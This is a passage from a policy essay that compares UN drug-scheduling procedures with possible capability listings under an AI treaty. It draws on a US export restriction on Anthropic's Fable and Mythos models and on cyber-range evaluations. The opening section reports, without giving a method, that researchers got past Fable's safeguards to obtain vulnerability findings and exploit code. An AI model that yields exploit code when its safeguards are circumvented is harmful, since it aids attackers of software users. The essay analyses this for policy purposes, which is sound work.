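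The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were accurate, the technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

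Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had made its own assessment of the danger of letting the model spread. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter of this kind.

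In these "is informed" letters, the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. The department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

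The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners from every country. Under American rules, showing technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable's users see its answers but never receive the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival might train its own model on a very large number of those answers. The essay considers that argument weak because giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code does not count as an export under the same rules, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

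A Biden administration rule would have added a category for model weights to the United States' public list of controlled exports, but the Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. The category would have settled whether sending weights abroad required a licence, but it might still have left open whether a company needed one to let its model answer a foreign user's question. An AI treaty should therefore state separately whether each restriction applies to possessing the weights, transferring them or using the model over the internet.

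### How the models returned

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things, DW reports.

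Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more coding requests that are harmless. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A national authority enforcing a capability list would need a similar measure to decide when a failed safeguard justified withdrawing a model, but it should not rely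 on one that only the developers control.

The drug system would have handled the dispute differently. Under a public schedule, a company knows which substances are controlled and what it must do to trade in them. The Commerce Department's letter named two products, without a published threshold for testing other models. Anthropic knew that it needed a licence, but not what would remove that requirement.

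### A framework that nobody outside can read

The government finished its voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. The companies invited to the White House accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

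The definition was no clearer in September. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". He calls this a moving benchmark. The executive order does not use this wording and leaves the threshold to the National Security Agency. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. But Axios reports a condition of state-of-the-art capabilities, which also depends on a comparison with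 other models.

A moving definition would be a poor way to carry out a treaty, even though it saves governments from constantly revising a number. A model could drop out of the category without becoming any safer, as it could under the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. Secrecy would make matters worse, because other governments could not check whether the United States was applying an entry without seeing which models its rules covered. Some test questions may have to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but the capability and the resulting duties could still be public.

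### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian one, agree that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Conner cites the cases of both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It launched the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in July.

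Writing for Cato, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He dislikes that idea too, but such an agency would at least have to follow a known procedure, give public reasons and allow appeals.

The text of the order supports the government's position that participation is voluntary. The licence requirement for Fable and Mythos came from export law, not from the order. But Kessler's testimony weakens that distinction. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A company that hears this from the official in charge of export controls has good reason to treat a request as a requirement.

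Londoño's conclusion that companies which refuse the tests will likely face retaliation goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic had not refused and, by its own account, had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the letter still came. The case is better evidence that cooperation gave the company no assurance about what would happen next.

The two think tanks disagree about how much power the government should have. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require disclosure, allow court review, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn the decision. Londoño wants a narrower law that covers only significant risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive about the order, because a government test for dangerous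 capabilities could later support mandatory rules.

If the United States joined an AI treaty, Congress could meet several of these demands with a provision modeled on section 811(d). An agency would have to control each capability on the international list and cite the relevant entry when it restricted a model. Companies could then challenge the restriction in court if their model did not have the capability. The provision would need one change from section 811(d), which lets the DEA skip the usual findings about a drug. Congress could let the agency act without a new debate over whether the capability is dangerous, but still require evidence that the model has it.

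## How long a listing takes

The Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos with a single letter, but an international drug listing takes months at best and often years. Each stage, from noticing a new drug to the listing taking legal effect, adds delay.

### From first report to legal effect

The latest full cycle ran from the Expert Committee's meeting in October 2025 to 25 November 2026. It brought three drugs under control: the nitazenes isotonitazepyne and N-desethyl etonitazene, and the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA. The table combines the meeting date with dates from UNODC.

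| Stage | Isotonitazepyne | N-desethyl etonitazene | MDMB-FUBINACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to the UN | 2023 | 2021 | 2015 |
| Committee meeting | 20–22 October 2025 | 20–22 October 2025 | 20–22 October 2025 |
| Commission's vote | March 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Official notice | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| Legal effect | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
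| First report to legal effect | About 3 years | About 5 years | About 11 years |

The nitazene listings took legal effect 219 days (just over seven months) after the committee meeting ended. Most of that time was waiting. The committee met for three days and the Commission for five, but the meetings were more than four months apart, and the official notice took another eleven weeks. MDMB-FUBINACA took thirteen months because it came under the 1971 treaty, which adds 180 days after the notice.

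Governments can consult between the meetings, though some start late. The FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* notice invited public comments on 27 February 2026, ten days before the Commission's session opened.

The years before a committee meeting are harder to judge. MDMB-FUBINACA waited eleven years, but laboratories rarely reported it until recently. UNODC counted 5 detections in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the committee had little reason to review the drug much earlier.

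Waiting also saves work, because many new drugs disappear without a ban. UNODC (2026) reported in August that laboratories and governments had identified 1,525 new substances, and that they stay on a national market for less than two years on average. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* (Ramaekers, Bade and Hall, 2026) reports that states have brought only about 87 under international control since 2014. AI capabilities are less likely to disappear, because once developers know how to build a model that can do something, later models can usually do it too. An AI committee would therefore gain less by waiting.

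If the next cycle, which has already begun, follows the same timetable, any controls on the opioids that the committee considered in October 2026 will take effect around the end of May 2027. Controls on the benzodiazepines, which come under the 1971 treaty, would follow in November.

### Mephedrone, 2010 to 2015

Mephedrone is a stimulant similar to amphetamine. It appeared on the European market in 2007 and was at first legal to sell. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs noticed it in summer 2009 and wrote to the Home Secretary that December (ACMD, 2010). The UK government's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2010* (2010) made it a Class B drug from 16 April.

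The EU moved almost as quickly. Its drugs agency, EMCDDA, and its police agency, Europol, opened an inquiry into mephedrone in January 2010, and on 2 December member governments agreed to control the drug throughout the EU. The Council of the EU knew of two deaths in which mephedrone appeared to be the sole cause and at least 37 others in which it was present. It also noted that the UN system had never assessed the drug.

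In January 2014 the United Kingdom asked for international control of mephedrone. It wanted to use the drug as a "pathfinder" to show how the UN system could deal with new drugs, according to CND Blog's *CND Day 1* (2015). The Expert Committee first reviewed it that June. In March 2015 the Commission voted 47 to 0, with one abstention, to put mephedrone in Schedule II of the 1971 treaty. By then officials had linked it to 60 deaths in Britain, according to the UK government's *UK secures UN ban on 'legal high' mephedrone* (2015). The listing took effect at the beginning of November.

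International control therefore came about five and a half years after the British ban:

| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| British ban to notification | 45 months |
| Notification to committee meeting | 5 months |
| Committee meeting to vote | 9 months |
| Vote to legal effect | 8 months |

Two-thirds of the delay came before the formal procedure began. The United Kingdom or any of the eleven EU countries that already controlled the drug could have notified the UN in 2010. The Expert Committee did not meet between 2006 and 2012, which may explain part of the wait, but not the last year and a half. A faster committee would have made little difference until someone notified the UN.

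The choice of treaty also affected how long a listing took. The committee and the Commission considered AH-7921, a synthetic opioid, at the same meetings as mephedrone. Because AH-7921 came under the Single Convention, its listing took effect on 8 May 2015, six months before mephedrone's, according to UNODC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs decision on international control of NPS* (2015).

The early stages also took up most of the coca leaf review. About 28 of the 30 months between Bolivia's request and the outcome passed before the committee met. Jelsma and Walsh say the meeting was shorter than usual because WHO lacked money.

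### What the delay costs and what it buys

Slow decisions can be better. In *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs*, Coulson and Caulkins (2012) examined how the UN and five countries had treated 63 substances that had emerged since 1971. They thought that at most seven of the American decisions might be errors. Arguably, the United States had made only two serious mistakes, one by controlling a drug and one by failing to control another. The United States often acted first, and other countries mostly reached the same conclusions.

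The study also found that a temporary ban could improve the final decision, because delaying that decision by 12 to 18 months sometimes gave officials much more research to consider.

These results are encouraging, but they have limits. Coulson and Caulkins judged decisions by the treaties' own aims, which give no weight to recreational or religious use. They also found that new drugs had emerged at a fairly steady rate, but governments now face a much larger market. UNODC recorded 110 substances for the first time in its 2025/6 reporting period.

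### Provisional control and temporary bans

Both the 1961 Single Convention and the 1971 treaty allow provisional control, which means restricting a substance before the review and final vote are complete. Under the Single Convention, governments must consider applying Schedule I controls to a newly notified substance, and the Commission can order them to apply those controls while the review continues. Under the 1971 treaty, governments must consider provisional control if the evidence suggests that the substance belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, but the Commission cannot order it. An earlier draft of the 1971 treaty would have made provisional control compulsory in some cases, but the conference that adopted the treaty dropped the idea.

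Governments have hardly used these powers. Hallam and colleagues found only one serious attempt before 2014. In 1981 governments considered provisional control for pentazocine, an opioid painkiller, but decided against it and scheduled the drug in the ordinary way three years later. The United Kingdom invoked the 1971 provision for mephedrone in 2014, but the Commission could only have passed a resolution asking other governments to act. Ten years later, a speaker quoted in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), apparently an American official, was still recommending provisional control as an option to explore.

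National shortcuts have been used much more often. Section 811(h) of the US Controlled Substances Act lets the DEA temporarily put a drug in the American Schedule I to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA must give thirty days' notice and inform the health department, but it does not have to wait for a full scientific evaluation. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended for one more. The DEA has used this power on dozens of substances since the mid-1980s, including U-47700.

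Britain can act even faster. On 31 March 2015 its advisory council recommended temporary control of five stimulants, and the order was in force on 10 April, according to UNODC (2015).

The main objection to these shortcuts is that they restrict a substance before scientists have finished examining it. This could have happened with the anaesthetic ketamine. In March 2014 China asked for it to go into Schedule I of the 1971 treaty, the strictest category. WHO's experts again advised against any international control, noting that more than 100 countries had ketamine on their own lists of essential medicines. China lowered its request to Schedule IV, and in March 2015 it proposed postponing the decision. If governments had applied provisional control in the meantime, hospitals could have faced the strictest restrictions for a year on a drug they needed for surgery.

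Temporary bans can also be hard to undo. Ramaekers and colleagues compare drug classification to a ratchet, because officials demand more evidence to relax controls than to impose them, and the controls hinder the research that could provide that evidence. The Commission listed methylone, a stimulant, alongside mephedrone in 2015, when WHO judged that methylone had no therapeutic value. A placebo-controlled trial has since found that methylone reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder for at least 64 days.

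A notice period can help prevent mistakes even in an emergency procedure. In 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the main active compounds of kratom, a plant that people in South-East Asia use for pain and fatigue. Scientists and members of the public objected during the notice period, and the DEA withdrew the plan before the ban took effect.

### The same delays at the pace of AI

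METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

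If that rate continued, the time horizon would double every 3.6 months, so it would grow by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) during a delay of n months.

| Delay in the drug system | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 180-day wait under the 1971 treaty | 5.9 | 1.6 | About 3 times |
| Nitazenes, committee meeting to legal effect | 7.2 | 2.0 | About 4 times |
| MDMB-FUBINACA, committee meeting to legal effect | 13.1 | 3.6 | About 12 times |
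| Mephedrone, notification to legal effect | 22 | 6.1 | About 70 times |
| Coca leaf, request to outcome | 30 | 8.3 | About 320 times |

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tests. A threefold increase would bring that to about two weeks of full-time work, and a 320-fold increase would bring it to more than four years.

This calculation extrapolates one measure and does not predict harm. A model with a time horizon 320 times as long would not be 320 times as dangerous, and an attacker may need a model that succeeds more than half the time. The trend could also slow or speed up. If the doubling time were twice as long, the time horizon would grow about 18-fold over 30 months instead of 320-fold. Even then, the models on the market at the end of a review would be very different from the ones that prompted it.

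The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. These tests are closer to something a capability list might cover. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

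The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the results do not show that the models could break into a well-defended company. They still show how little time there would be to list a capability under a treaty. If an expert committee had met in April and recommended a listing, it would have come into force in November on the nitazene timetable, only weeks before the institute reported that models had beaten its hardest network.

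Openly downloadable models create a deadline for listing, since nobody can recall them after release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap may be larger for some dangerous capabilities. In October, the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The nitazene timetable, at just over seven months, would be about four months too slow by the first estimate and slightly too slow by the second, even if the committee met on the day a closed model first showed the capability.

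The delay would matter less once a capability was listed, because a well-written entry could cover later models without another vote. New kinds of danger and changes to existing thresholds would still have to go through the whole procedure.

### Standing committees

An AI treaty could have an expert committee and a voting body that meet every month, or whenever a case is ready. If the experts took a month, governments voted within another month and the decision took legal effect on notice, a listing would take about two months. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow by about half in that time, compared with a fourfold increase over the nitazene timetable.

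This reform would still require the scientific review before the restriction, so it should cause fewer false alarms than an emergency power. But experts would have less time to check evidence, and governments less time to consult the people affected. Frequent meetings would also make it easier for rivals to keep bringing weak cases against a company. Even an unsuccessful case could take the company weeks of work and make customers nervous. The committee could limit this by dismissing weak cases after a short pre-review, as WHO's experts can.

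The mephedrone case shows that faster meetings would not be enough. The treaty would also need to require governments to notify the committee promptly, for example within two weeks of a national institute finding a possible new danger.

### Automatic triggers

Governments could agree in advance that legal controls will apply, without a vote, to any model that passes a particular test. For example, a model might pass by breaking into a specified simulated network, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. The controls could take effect as soon as an approved tester confirmed the result.

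A badly designed or badly run test would then cause a restriction that no expert had judged necessary. For example, an automatic rule might have counted the successful attacks in the UK institute's latest result, even though the models had received extra access by mistake. The same fault could affect every model tested. Developers would have to delay products, and security teams might lose tools for finding and repairing weaknesses.

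A trigger should therefore impose only duties that are easy to reverse. The developer might have to inform governments, tighten its security and keep the model's weights private for thirty days while a second institute repeats the test. If the second result differed, the duties would end. Stricter measures could wait for the committee's decision.

### Emergency listings that expire

Some dangers will appear for which there is no agreed test. The head of the expert body could list these temporarily, with each listing lapsing unless governments confirm it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty includes a power of this kind, limited to thirty days.

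The expiry date limits the harm from a false alarm but does not eliminate it. The American restriction on Fable kept the public from using the model for nearly three weeks, after a report whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. An international order could block access in every country at once. Officials might also renew orders routinely to avoid blame if something goes wrong. The treaty could counter this by allowing only one renewal and requiring new evidence and a vote for it.

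The right length for an emergency order is difficult to choose. An order lasting 12 to 18 months, which sometimes helped drug regulators, would keep a company out of the market for several generations of models. In that time, AI time horizons would double between 3.3 and 5 times, becoming 10 to 32 times as long. Ninety days would harm the company less but might not give scientists enough time to settle the question. They could work faster if the order let approved researchers keep using the model.

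Ramaekers and colleagues propose a similar provisional category for drugs, which would block general sale but permit licensed research. A 2025 Czech law has a temporary category for substances whose risks are uncertain. Officials can put a drug there quickly and later move it to stricter or lighter control, and kratom ended up in the lightest category.

For AI, the case for an emergency order is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication cannot be undone and a mistaken order would delay it by only ninety days.

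### Listing a capability before any model has it

Listing is quickest when governments finish it before the danger exists. They could define a capability, agree on what evidence would show that a model has it, and settle the resulting duties. The entry would then take effect only when a model met the definition. OpenAI already does something like this in its *Preparedness Framework*, which defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability before any of its models had reached it. The UK institute says its December result supports a "Critical" rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

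The drug treaties are little help here, because WHO's experts need evidence about an actual substance. An AI committee would have to rely on forecasts, and some would be wrong. If a listed capability never appeared, the listing would do little direct harm, since no model would face restrictions. But developers would still have to test every new model for it, and a long list of unlikely dangers could leave testers less time for more likely ones.

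A false alarm would do more harm if the capability did appear but proved harmless or mainly useful. An entry on "finding unknown software vulnerabilities", for instance, could restrict the programs that companies use to repair their own systems. The committee should therefore review each advance entry when the first model comes close to meeting it, and entries not reviewed for two years should lapse. Governments would still need emergency orders for unpredicted dangers.

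## Listing single substances and listing whole classes

JWH-018 and JWH-073 are synthetic cannabinoids whose side chains differ in length by one carbon atom. In November 2016, when JWH-018 was already in Schedule II of the 1971 treaty, WHO's experts left JWH-073 unlisted for the second time. Faster meetings would not solve this problem, because a chemist can change a listed molecule slightly, keep much of its effect, and sell the new drug until someone reviews it.

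The Single Convention covers the simplest changes to a listed drug. A Schedule I entry automatically includes the drug's salts, esters and ethers, and most of its isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. But lengthening a side chain usually produces a new substance, which needs its own review, recommendation and vote.

### More drugs than entries

UNODC's *What are NPS?* defines a new psychoactive substance as a drug of abuse that may threaten public health but is not controlled by the 1961 or 1971 treaty. Such a drug may be decades old but only recently on sale. UNODC keeps a substance in its statistics even after the treaties cover it.

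The EU's drugs agency was monitoring 1,050 new substances at the end of 2025, including 50 that European countries first reported that year (EUDA, 2026). The UN counts 1,525 worldwide, of which about 87, or less than 6 per cent, are under international control.

That percentage exaggerates the gap, because many of the drugs have disappeared, but countries still reported 698 different substances to UNODC in 2025/6, eight times as many as the Commission has ever listed. New drugs also appear faster than the Commission lists them. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 118 that laboratories first identified in 2024. In March 2025, the Commission listed five, according to UNODC's *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session* (2025).

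The synthetic opioid brorphine is an example of a listed drug being replaced by similar ones. The Commission listed it in 2022, and the number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023. Several close relatives appeared from 2024, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). UNODC has since counted eleven members of the family, known as orphines, and countries first reported nine of them in 2024 and 2025.

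Most of these drugs have no lawful trade, so the import permits and annual estimates that come with a listing have little to regulate. According to CND Blog's notes on a 2024 Commission meeting, an American delegate asked whether scheduling was becoming mainly a signal to criminals to stop using certain substances. If so, criminals can also infer from the listing of a single molecule which ones are still legal.

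### Substantial similarity in American law

Governments have tried several ways of covering drugs they have not named. Under a law Congress passed in 1986, US courts treat an analogue of a controlled drug as an American Schedule I drug if the seller intends it for human consumption. Prosecutors must show that the analogue's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the American Schedule I or II. They must also show that its effect is substantially similar or stronger, or that the defendant presented it as having such an effect.

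Under the Single Convention, WHO's experts also judge whether a new drug is similar to old ones, but they do so before anyone has to obey a listing. Under the American law, a jury decides after the drug has been sold. Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, and one jury's finding does not bind the next, so the same drug can count as an analogue in one trial and not in another. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a stimulant called AET because the law was too vague for the defendants to know that AET was illegal.

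Most courts have upheld the law, partly because prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a seller must have known either that the drug was illegal or which features made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who make an honest mistake but makes convictions harder to obtain.

### Definitions by chemical structure

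A structural definition describes a molecular skeleton and the changes to it that the law covers. When Britain banned mephedrone in April 2010, it also used such a definition to ban a family of related stimulants. Within about three months it had to ban another stimulant, naphyrone, separately, because the definition required a single ring of carbon atoms at one end of the molecule and naphyrone has two fused rings there.

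The American definition of fentanyl-related substances works similarly. It lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of the groups attached to its central ring. A chemist can check a new molecule against the list before making it, so the definition gives much clearer notice than the "substantially similar" standard.

But chemical structure is an imperfect guide to danger. In 1985 the DEA temporarily banned benzylfentanyl, whose molecule is one carbon atom shorter than fentanyl's. The drug proved essentially inactive, and the DEA let the ban lapse. A class definition will therefore probably cover some harmless substances, and nobody has to test them before the ban applies.

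International listings rarely use class definitions. WHO reviews substances one at a time, and Article 3 of the Single Convention requires a finding about "a substance", so experts would struggle to show that every possible member of a class qualifies. By mid-2025 countries had reported 30 nitazenes to UNODC, and the Commission had listed ten of them individually since 2021.

### Britain's ban by effect

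The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines a class of substances by effect rather than chemical structure. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition includes beer and coffee, so the act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs that other laws already control. It bans production, supply and import, but not possession for personal use outside prison.

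A seller who changes a molecule escapes this definition only if the change removes the effect. But the effect is hard to prove. The government's drug advisers warned in 2015 that nobody could prove psychoactivity beyond doubt without testing a substance on people, and prosecutors have to rely mainly on laboratory tests of how it acts on receptors.

It was also unclear whether the act covered some familiar products. In 2016 the government accepted advice that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen blood vessels, were outside the act because they affect the brain only indirectly. Two years later the Court of Appeal ruled in a case about nitrous oxide that an indirect effect was enough, which put the status of poppers in doubt again.

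The act largely ended open sales. A Home Office review in 2018 found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018. The ban may have deterred casual buyers without helping the people at greatest risk, who could still buy from dealers. Britain also still lists individual drugs and chemical families under its older law, which carries heavier penalties.

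### Groups of precursors

The 1988 treaty's lists of precursors had the same weakness as the drug schedules. The Commission listed three ingredients for amphetamine and methamphetamine in 2014, 2019 and 2020, and each time traffickers switched to a substitute. One substitute was P-2-P methyl glycidic acid, which they could also use in the form of its esters. An ester is made from an acid and an alcohol, so changing the alcohol produces a different chemical that serves the same purpose.

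INCB's *Notification from the President of the International Narcotics Control Board* (2023) recommended listing the acid and eight esters together. At first the Narcotics Board had evidence of trafficking in only the acid and its methyl ester, and it added the other seven esters to prevent "an instant shift" to them. Police seized one of the seven, the ethyl ester, in August 2023, during the review. The Narcotics Board knew of no seizures of the other six, but traffickers could process them with the same equipment and methods.

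None of the 55 governments that replied objected, largely because the chemicals have almost no legitimate use outside research. The Commission approved this group and a similar one in March 2024, and the 16 listings took effect that December, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025).

These are still closed lists, because they name each ester. China's 2024 controls go further and cover the acid "and its esters" without naming them, according to CIRS Group's *Seven Substances Added to the Administration of Precursor Chemicals in China*. The Chinese controls therefore apply to an ester that nobody has made yet, while the treaty does not.

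Listing related chemicals together also does not cover unrelated substitutes. Of the 147 substances in incidents that governments reported to the Narcotics Board in the year to November 2024, only 18 were under international control. Traffickers have made "designer precursors" specifically to avoid controls, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). A Commission proposal from December 2025 would require a special licence for them.

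### What followed the class controls on fentanyl and nitazenes

The United States temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in February 2018. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. China, then a major source of these drugs, has controlled the class since May 2019.

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from seizures. The US Government Accountability Office found that police encounters with fentanyl-related substances fell by almost 90 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. American officials reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl and related substances from China nearly stopped after China acted.

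The two bans overlapped, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed. Traffickers had another reason to abandon the less common variants. Mexican groups were making large amounts of ordinary fentanyl from imported chemicals, which Chinese suppliers increasingly sold them.

Death counts are a poor measure of how well either ban worked. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. Most involved fentanyl itself, which was illegal to sell without authorisation long before the class controls. The rise therefore does not show that the class controls failed. The controls also cannot explain the later fall on their own, since they were in place throughout.

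But new drug families did spread after the controls. An alert from the intergovernmental Colombo Plan (2026) describes "a recurring pattern" in which Chinese suppliers move to a new family after each class control. The table shows this sequence alongside evidence of other causes.

| Control | What followed | Evidence of other causes |
|---|---|---|
| China's class control on fentanyls, May 2019 | Nitazenes spread around the world | Laboratories had found a nitazene in Europe by April 2019, and the number of new opioids was already growing |
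| International listing of brorphine alone, 2022 | Reports of brorphine fell, and other orphines appeared from 2024 | The gap of about two years makes the connection less certain |
| China's class control on nitazenes, July 2025 | Detections of nitazenes fell in an American laboratory's overdose cases, and detections of orphines rose | One of the main orphines, cychlorphine, had been spreading since 2024 |

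A link between the fentanyl control and nitazenes is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. China had promised the control in December 2018, so suppliers had time to prepare. But the market was already diversifying before China acted. The number of new opioids on world markets rose from 14 in 2015 to 56 in 2019 and 87 in 2020, according to a UN report quoted by Drug Policy Facts.

China also named nitazenes individually at first. It added 46 new substances, including nitazenes, to its controls in July 2024, and its drug control office then found substitutes for those nitazenes, China Daily (2025) reported. China extended control to the whole class a year later.

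The evidence on orphines is more detailed. The American laboratory first detected cychlorphine in mid-2024, a year before China controlled nitazenes, so the control did not create the drug. But by January 2026 the laboratory had found the drug in 25 fatal overdoses, and the vast majority of those samples arrived in late 2025 and early 2026. By May, countries had reported 78 deaths involving cychlorphine, according to UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026).

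Some of that increase may reflect better testing. Few toxicology laboratories test fully for orphines, and the reference samples needed to identify these drugs have only recently become widely available. The American figures also come only from places that send samples to the laboratories involved. The most likely explanation is that China's control sped up a change that had already begun, but nobody has measured by how much.

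A supplier can replace a single listed substance with a close chemical relative, but to replace a whole listed class it needs a different molecular skeleton, which it can find in old pharmaceutical research. The new family may be more dangerous at first because users and doctors know less about it. For example, cychlorphine was about ten times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests, and test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes do not detect it.

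By June 2026 China controlled 412 non-medical drugs individually, including 16 new entries, and three whole classes: fentanyl-related substances, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes (Xinhua, *China places 16 more narcotic, psychotropic substances under control*, 2026). China therefore still has to name drugs one by one, even though it also controls whole classes.

### The general purpose criterion

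The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon partly by its intended use, so the definition does not rely on a list. It covers every toxic chemical and its precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and a water company can store it in large amounts, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army fills a bomb with it. The treaty's inspectorate concluded that Syria's air force had used chlorine this way, and the chemical's absence from the schedules was no defense.

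Because intent is hard to prove, the treaty also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with their stated purpose. For example, a laboratory might need a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but it could not justify having several tonnes.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines the Chemical Weapons Convention for lessons on AI agreements and puts verification first among its findings. It contrasts the convention with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite having joined the biological treaty, until defectors exposed the programme. A broad ban on harmful purposes therefore still needs a narrower list, like the chemical treaty's schedules, so that inspectors know where to start.

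### Named models and their descendants

The drug and chemical sources do not cover how to define entries on an AI list, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from them.

A list of named AI models would become outdated even faster than a list of named drugs. A list naming Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would not cover their successors. Names also identify AI models less reliably than drugs. Morphine is always the same molecule, but a developer can retrain a model without renaming it, or sell one model under two names.

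Governments could extend each entry to any model made by further training the listed model's weights, much as China's precursor list covers an acid and its esters. That would stop a company from escaping the list with a minor modification. It would not cover an equally capable model that a rival trained from scratch, just as a control on nitazenes does not cover orphines.

The precursor groups were easy to approve because their members had almost no legitimate use. Most descendants of a general-purpose model would have ordinary uses, such as translation or customer service, and some might have lost the dangerous capability. Governments would need a way to exempt such models.

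### Definitions by design, effect and purpose

Class definitions for AI could follow the same three approaches as the drug and chemical laws.

A definition by design would cover models with a particular technical feature, such as training compute above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, so they have fair notice. But training compute is a weaker guide to danger than chemical structure is. A small model trained on data about viruses might be more useful for making a biological weapon than a much larger general model, and it could still fall below the threshold.

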